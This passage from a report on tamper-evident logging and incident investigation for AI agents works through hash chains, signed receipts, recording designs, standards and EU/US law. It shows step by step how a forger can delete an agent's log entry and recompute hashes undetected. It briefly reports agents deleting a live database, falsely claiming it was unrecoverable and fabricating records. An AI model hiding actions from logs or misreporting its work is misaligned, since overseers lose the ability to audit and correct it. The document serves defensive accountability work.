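Finally, whoever runs the recorder can rewrite its records. Dai and colleagues checked their records against the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched exactly. B could do the same with P's copies if P still had them.

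### Removing one entry from a chain of four

A hash chain makes each entry's hash depend on the hash before it. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but small numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose that software turns the text of entry *i* into a number *m*ᵢ and calculates the hash as

*h*ᵢ = (31 × *h*ᵢ₋₁ + *i* + *m*ᵢ) mod 1,000

where *h*₀ is 0 and "mod 1,000" keeps only the last three digits. Run 27's log might then look like this:

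| Number | Entry | *m* | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the shop's product list | 411 | 000 | 412 |
| 2 | Reads a saved password | 303 | 412 | 077 |
| 3 | Deletes the catalogue | 775 | 077 | 165 |
| 4 | Tells the customer the job is done | 152 | 165 | 271 |

If somebody removes entry 3 and changes nothing else, the entry numbers jump from 2 to 4. Entry 4 also gives the previous hash as 165, but entry 2, which now comes before it, has the hash 077. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, includes a program that distinguishes these two signs from an entry whose text no longer matches its own hash. An investigator can therefore tell a missing entry from an edited one.

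A more careful forger renumbers entry 4 as entry 3 and recalculates its hash:

(31 × 77 + 3 + 152) mod 1,000 = 542

The shortened log has no gap and every hash is correct. Removing the last entry is even easier, because nothing after it needs changing.

In 1998, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a way to protect logs on a machine that an intruder might later take over. The machine starts with a secret key that a trusted computer also holds. It uses the key to authenticate one entry, hashes the key to make the next one, and erases the old key. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so an intruder who takes over the machine at entry 4 can't forge new versions of entries 1 to 3. The trusted computer can regenerate every key and check every entry.

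This protects only what the machine recorded before the takeover. An agent that controls its recorder from the start can write false entries using valid keys.

### Giving the latest hash to an outsider

The careful forgery also fails if B has already given the hash 271 to an outsider, because the shortened log ends in 542. The outsider could be a timestamping service, a public log or even the bookshop. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes using a blockchain, points out that people still have to trust the operator if the operator controls the append-only log.

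The longer B waits between publishing hashes, the more time it has to alter new log entries without anyone noticing. If it publishes one hash at 14:00 and the next at 15:00, it has most of an hour to remove the entry for the 14:03 deletion.

Checking a long chain is also slow, since an outsider has to recalculate every hash from a known point onwards. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach replaced the chain with a tree. Their program hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one root hash is left. To prove that an entry is in the log, the log's keeper supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the way to the root. For a log of 80 million entries, this proof took about 3 kilobytes, while a simple chain might need 800 megabytes. The keeper can also prove that a later version of the log only adds entries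 to an earlier one.

The tree would also let B show the shop the one entry about its catalogue without revealing what any other customer's agents had done.

### A valid chain can still be incomplete

The shortened log ending in 542 is exactly what B would have had if its recorder had never logged the deletion. B would then have published 542 from the start, and every check would succeed.

To test this, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent called aider and made the agent write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain was valid in all 28 runs, but comparing the agent's records with the outside record exposed the false entries every time.

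Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that no better seal on a log would reveal an action the agent left out. Zhao compares a history in which the agent did only what is in its log with one in which it did one more thing and didn't log it. The log, its signatures and its published hashes are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them which history happened.

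A claim is therefore easier to refute than to support. Zhao gives the invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. One email with no recorded approval refutes this, if the record of approvals is complete. Supporting it requires an independent record of every email. If the firm's signed log contains three emails and its mail server's log contains four, the agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the signed log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

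A is in the same position with its claim that none of its agents deleted the catalogue.

### Receipts from both sides of a tool call

Signed receipts are a deliberate way to record the same event in two organisations' logs. Suppose the shop accepts deletions only from agents that sign them. B's software would send the exact command, the time, a sequence number and a session identifier, all signed with B's key. The shop would check the signature, carry out the command and return a signed receipt containing a hash of B's request, the outcome and the time on the shop's clock. Each side would keep both messages.

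This would have settled most of the bookshop case in minutes. Nobody could have sent the request under A's name without A's key, and investigators could have matched the two entries by their hash, without estimating clock offset or accidental matches. If the logs later contradicted each other, investigators could often use the signatures to identify the party at fault, as in PeerReview. The session identifier could be a random string that only B can connect to run 27, so the shop would learn nothing about B's customers.

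One party still has to sign last, so the shop could delete the catalogue and never send the receipt, which would leave B with a request and no answer. The exchange also covers only requests that use it, so an agent that logs in to the shop's server with a stolen password produces no receipts.

A receipt doesn't show that the customer wanted the deletion either. In another part of Zhao's example, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one for that email. The confirmation shows only that the agent's own interface recorded a click. Zhao's policy requires the server's permission to name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash. B could similarly require a customer's approval of a deletion to name the shop and the catalogue, and could let customers approve several deletions at once so that they don't start clicking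 without reading.

Several products already offer receipts. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists one called ProofTrail, a Python library advertised as providing "tamper-proof receipts for AI agents". Buyers should ask whose key signs the receipt, because a receipt signed by the agent's own software is no more independent as evidence than the deployer's log.

### HANSARD's recording points and grades of evidence

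HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues, combines most of these parts. It places recorders at five points that an agent can't avoid if it is to do anything:

| Recording point | Possible entry in the bookshop case |
|---|---|
| Call to the model | The reply in which the model tells run 27 to run the script |
| Tool call | Run 27's command to run it |
| Message between agents | A note from run 19 that the script is ready |
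| Write to memory | Run 12 saving the password |
| Delegation | A main agent giving run 27 its task |

The recorders aren't AI agents, so instructions written in the log can't affect them. They keep their signing keys in protected hardware. Each point numbers its entries in sequence, so a missing number triggers an alarm as soon as the next entry arrives. The recorders continually publish root hashes to a public append-only log.

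Sardianos and colleagues say the result proves completeness, but only for the channels they record. The recorder at the second point in the table would log the command that started the script but might miss the request the script then sent to the shop.

The design therefore requires the deployer to seal and publish a statement, called a readiness profile, before the system starts work. The profile lists the recorded channels and any known unrecorded ones, how long the deployer will keep the logs, what it will save for replays, and when the system should pause for a human. If a log is missing later, a court can check whether the deployer had promised to keep it. This is perhaps the most useful idea in the design, and it would take very little effort to adopt without the rest.

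The profile also limits how strong the evidence can later be:

| Grade | Evidence | What it supports | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from the trace | Hypotheses only | None |
| E1 | A sealed record, with proof that nothing was changed or omitted | A description of what was recorded | Recording points and provisions for replay |
| E2 | E1, plus replays without the suspected cause | A claim about the cause | Same as E1 |
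| E3 | E2, plus independent recorders in other organisations | Naming a responsible party | Standing agreements between the organisations |

The order of the grades causes a problem because E3 requires E2, and Sardianos and colleagues say investigators should withhold E2 when a closed model may have changed since the event. Under a strict reading, nobody could name B as responsible if run 27 used such a model, even if the shop held B's signed deletion request. Yet the signature seems enough to show that the request came from B's key, whatever made the agent send it. It would be better to grade evidence about who acted separately from evidence about why.

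Sardianos and colleagues don't know whether companies could afford to run the system at full scale. Dai and colleagues' simpler recorder gives some idea of the storage needed. Their outside record needed to be 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but their storage method increased that to 2.78 times. Storing both would take a deployer roughly two to four times as much space as storing the records alone.

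### Current standards and products

Standards bodies are writing rules for agents' identities and logs, but most are still drafts. Zhao reviewed several in September 2026.

| Document or product | Status | Contents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, from the internet standards body IETF | Draft, September 2026 | Identities and permissions for agents; tamper-evident audit records | Minimum log fields omit details such as an email's recipient |
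| OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* | Published December 2025 | Security advice, including logging those details | Advice, not a log format |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, August 2026 | Logging by AI systems | Not yet in force |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Draft, July 2026 | Documentation of models and datasets | Leaves whole systems for later |
| *aiAuthZ* | Research design, 2026 | Chained log of permission decisions | An outsider must hold the latest hash to expose a complete rewrite |
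| Dapr 1.18, software for running workflows | Released June 2026 | Detects changes to a workflow's history | Off by default |

AIMS comes closest to what the bookshop needs. But if B's log held only the minimum fields, it could record that an agent requested a deletion and not what the agent asked to delete. Zhao recommends adding such details and asking every deployment to name a second recorder for each kind of consequential action.

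Standards for identity are less settled than standards for logging. Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 review that found no standard in use for tracing an agent's authority back to a particular human. They add that the Model Context Protocol has no built-in audit function, and that A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, provides only an identifier for matching those messages.

### Identifying agents in advance

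If every agent had to present a verified identity, the shop could have named the sender's deployer at 14:02. Chocron and colleagues instead propose letting agents visit anonymously and using planted markers to reconstruct events when something goes wrong.

Reconstruction costs nothing until there is an incident, but it can then be very expensive. The bookshop could never afford an analysis like METR's, which covered only one side of one attack. Identification adds a small cost to every request, though most requests harm nobody, and thousands of companies that will never have a dispute have to pay it.

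A permanent identifier sent with each visit would let a shop follow one person's agent from purchase to purchase, and several shops could combine their records. Random identifiers that change with every session would prevent most of this tracking, if the deployer alone kept the list linking them to its customers. A shop would then need the deployer's help, or a court order, to learn more.

Neither approach works well against an agent whose deployer won't cooperate. A thief's agent won't present a true identity, and if it has stolen somebody else's key, the identity it presents will point to the key's owner. The shop could refuse unidentified agents, but an agent that uses an ordinary browser can look like a human visitor. Reconstruction is similarly weak when the attacker runs the model on their own computer.

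Identification is therefore most useful for honest companies whose agents make mistakes, and B may well be one. The shop could reasonably let anyone read its pages anonymously and require a signed identity only for changes and deletions. That would keep most visits private and still cover the kind of request that causes disputes.

### European law on logs and incident reports

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties. It uses "provider" for the company that puts an AI system on the market, which is usually the developer in this report's terms. Its rules on logs cover only "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems that are part of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

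An amendment delayed these rules. Cooley dates its publication to 24 July 2026 and its entry into force to 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls the new timetable for high-risk systems the amendment's most important practical change.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build systems that can log events automatically (Article 12) | Developers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
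| Keep those logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Developers and deployers, for logs they control | Same dates |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Developers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, but probably with little effect before the dates above |
| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |

Article 73 is in a different chapter from the delayed rules, so its date seems unchanged. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those delayed, and without them it's hard to say who has to report.

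When it does apply, a developer must normally report within 15 days of learning about an incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must also investigate, and under Article 73(6) it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

None of this would help the bookshop much. An agent that edits shop catalogues is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even if it did, the Act lets authorities demand the logs but gives a victim no similar right. Zhao adds that Article 12 requires logging without specifying which records would settle a particular claim, so a company could comply and still lack the records needed for the dispute.

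In October 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have helped victims prove what caused the harm and let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, applies to software and lets courts order disclosure of evidence. But it compensates only individuals, and it doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes, such as a shop's catalogue.

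### State law in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

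These laws concern catastrophic risks and a few related events, such as certain cases where a model deceives its developer. They don't set how long ordinary deployers must keep agents' logs. The bookshop would have to sue, and a court can then order B and P to hand over the records they have. It should immediately ask both in writing to preserve those records.

### How long the evidence lasts

The shop may have little time to write that letter. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a rule violation. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Both companies also offered zero-retention contracts, under which they kept nothing unless the law required it, so P might have no copy to preserve.

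Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation begins. They recommend a longer period for agents that make purchases or financial decisions, and would limit contracts without log retention to carefully chosen customers. They also want companies to record the model version, settings and changes to the surrounding software, because an investigator needs these for a replay.

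Keeping logs for a long time is risky because they contain private conversations and are a target for thieves. One compromise is to delete the contents but keep the hashes. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the recorder erases an entry's encrypted contents after a set time, logs the erasure and leaves the hash chain intact. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping hashes for years, since six months is short compared with how long intruders can go unnoticed or a lawsuit can last.

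The hashes alone would show that B's agent did something at 14:03:40, but not what. They become useful when somebody else still has the contents. If the shop had kept the exact request, an investigator could hash it and look for the same value in B's chain, long after B had erased its own copy.

This works only if both sides hash exactly the same text. It can also leak private information, because anyone who sees the hash of a short, predictable text can hash likely guesses until one matches. Adding a random string to each entry before hashing prevents that, but B would then have to give the string to the shop or keep it for as long as the hash.

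### Access when the suspect holds the logs

In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and provider, and it held nearly all the transcripts. Outsiders could see them only because OpenAI invited METR's team in.

METR had proposed rules for such investigations a month earlier. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. It wants investigators to find out which models were involved, which safeguards were on, whether agents colluded or deceived people, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. It also wants them to look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the company's planned fix would remove it.

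That requires much more than a set of logs. METR asks for complete transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability to run the models and search the training data. For the most thorough investigations, researchers would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner. OpenAI's invitation covered the transcripts and interviews, but not running the main model.

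Companies have reasons to limit access to their logs, since transcripts can contain customers' data and an agent's reasoning may reveal how a company trains its models. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work on the company's premises or through a specially built interface. Sardianos and colleagues would have companies publish only hashes of their logs and disclose the contents under legal process. Both arrangements protect secrets without letting the company edit the findings, a power that confidentiality doesn't fully justify. An independent referee could decide which passages are truly secret.

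An investigator who depends on companies' invitations also has a reason to avoid offending them. METR acknowledges that its team worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An earlier METR study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had more editorial independence than previous reviews, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but the companies took part voluntarily.

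Often nobody investigates an incident unless they are invited to. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* is a website with public files on past cases. In one case, from July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database, wrongly claimed that nobody could restore it, and fabricated records. When AI Investigations last reviewed the files, in June 2026, it had found no published formal investigation of any of the cases.

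*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give the government a role like the one it has in aviation and nuclear power. Developers would define in advance what counts as an incident and notify an agency when one occurs. The proposal concerns threats to national security, so it would not cover most disputes like the bookshop's. For the largest incidents, though, a legal duty seems necessary, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to let outsiders investigate voluntarily.

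Hashes could make even a voluntary investigation more reliable. Suppose OpenAI had given an outsider a daily root hash of all its agents' transcripts and a count of them. METR's team could then have checked the full set against the hashes and searched it with its own program inside OpenAI's building, taking away only the results. It wouldn't have had to rely on OpenAI's first selection, which missed most of the relevant activity. The hashes still wouldn't have shown whether OpenAI had recorded every run.
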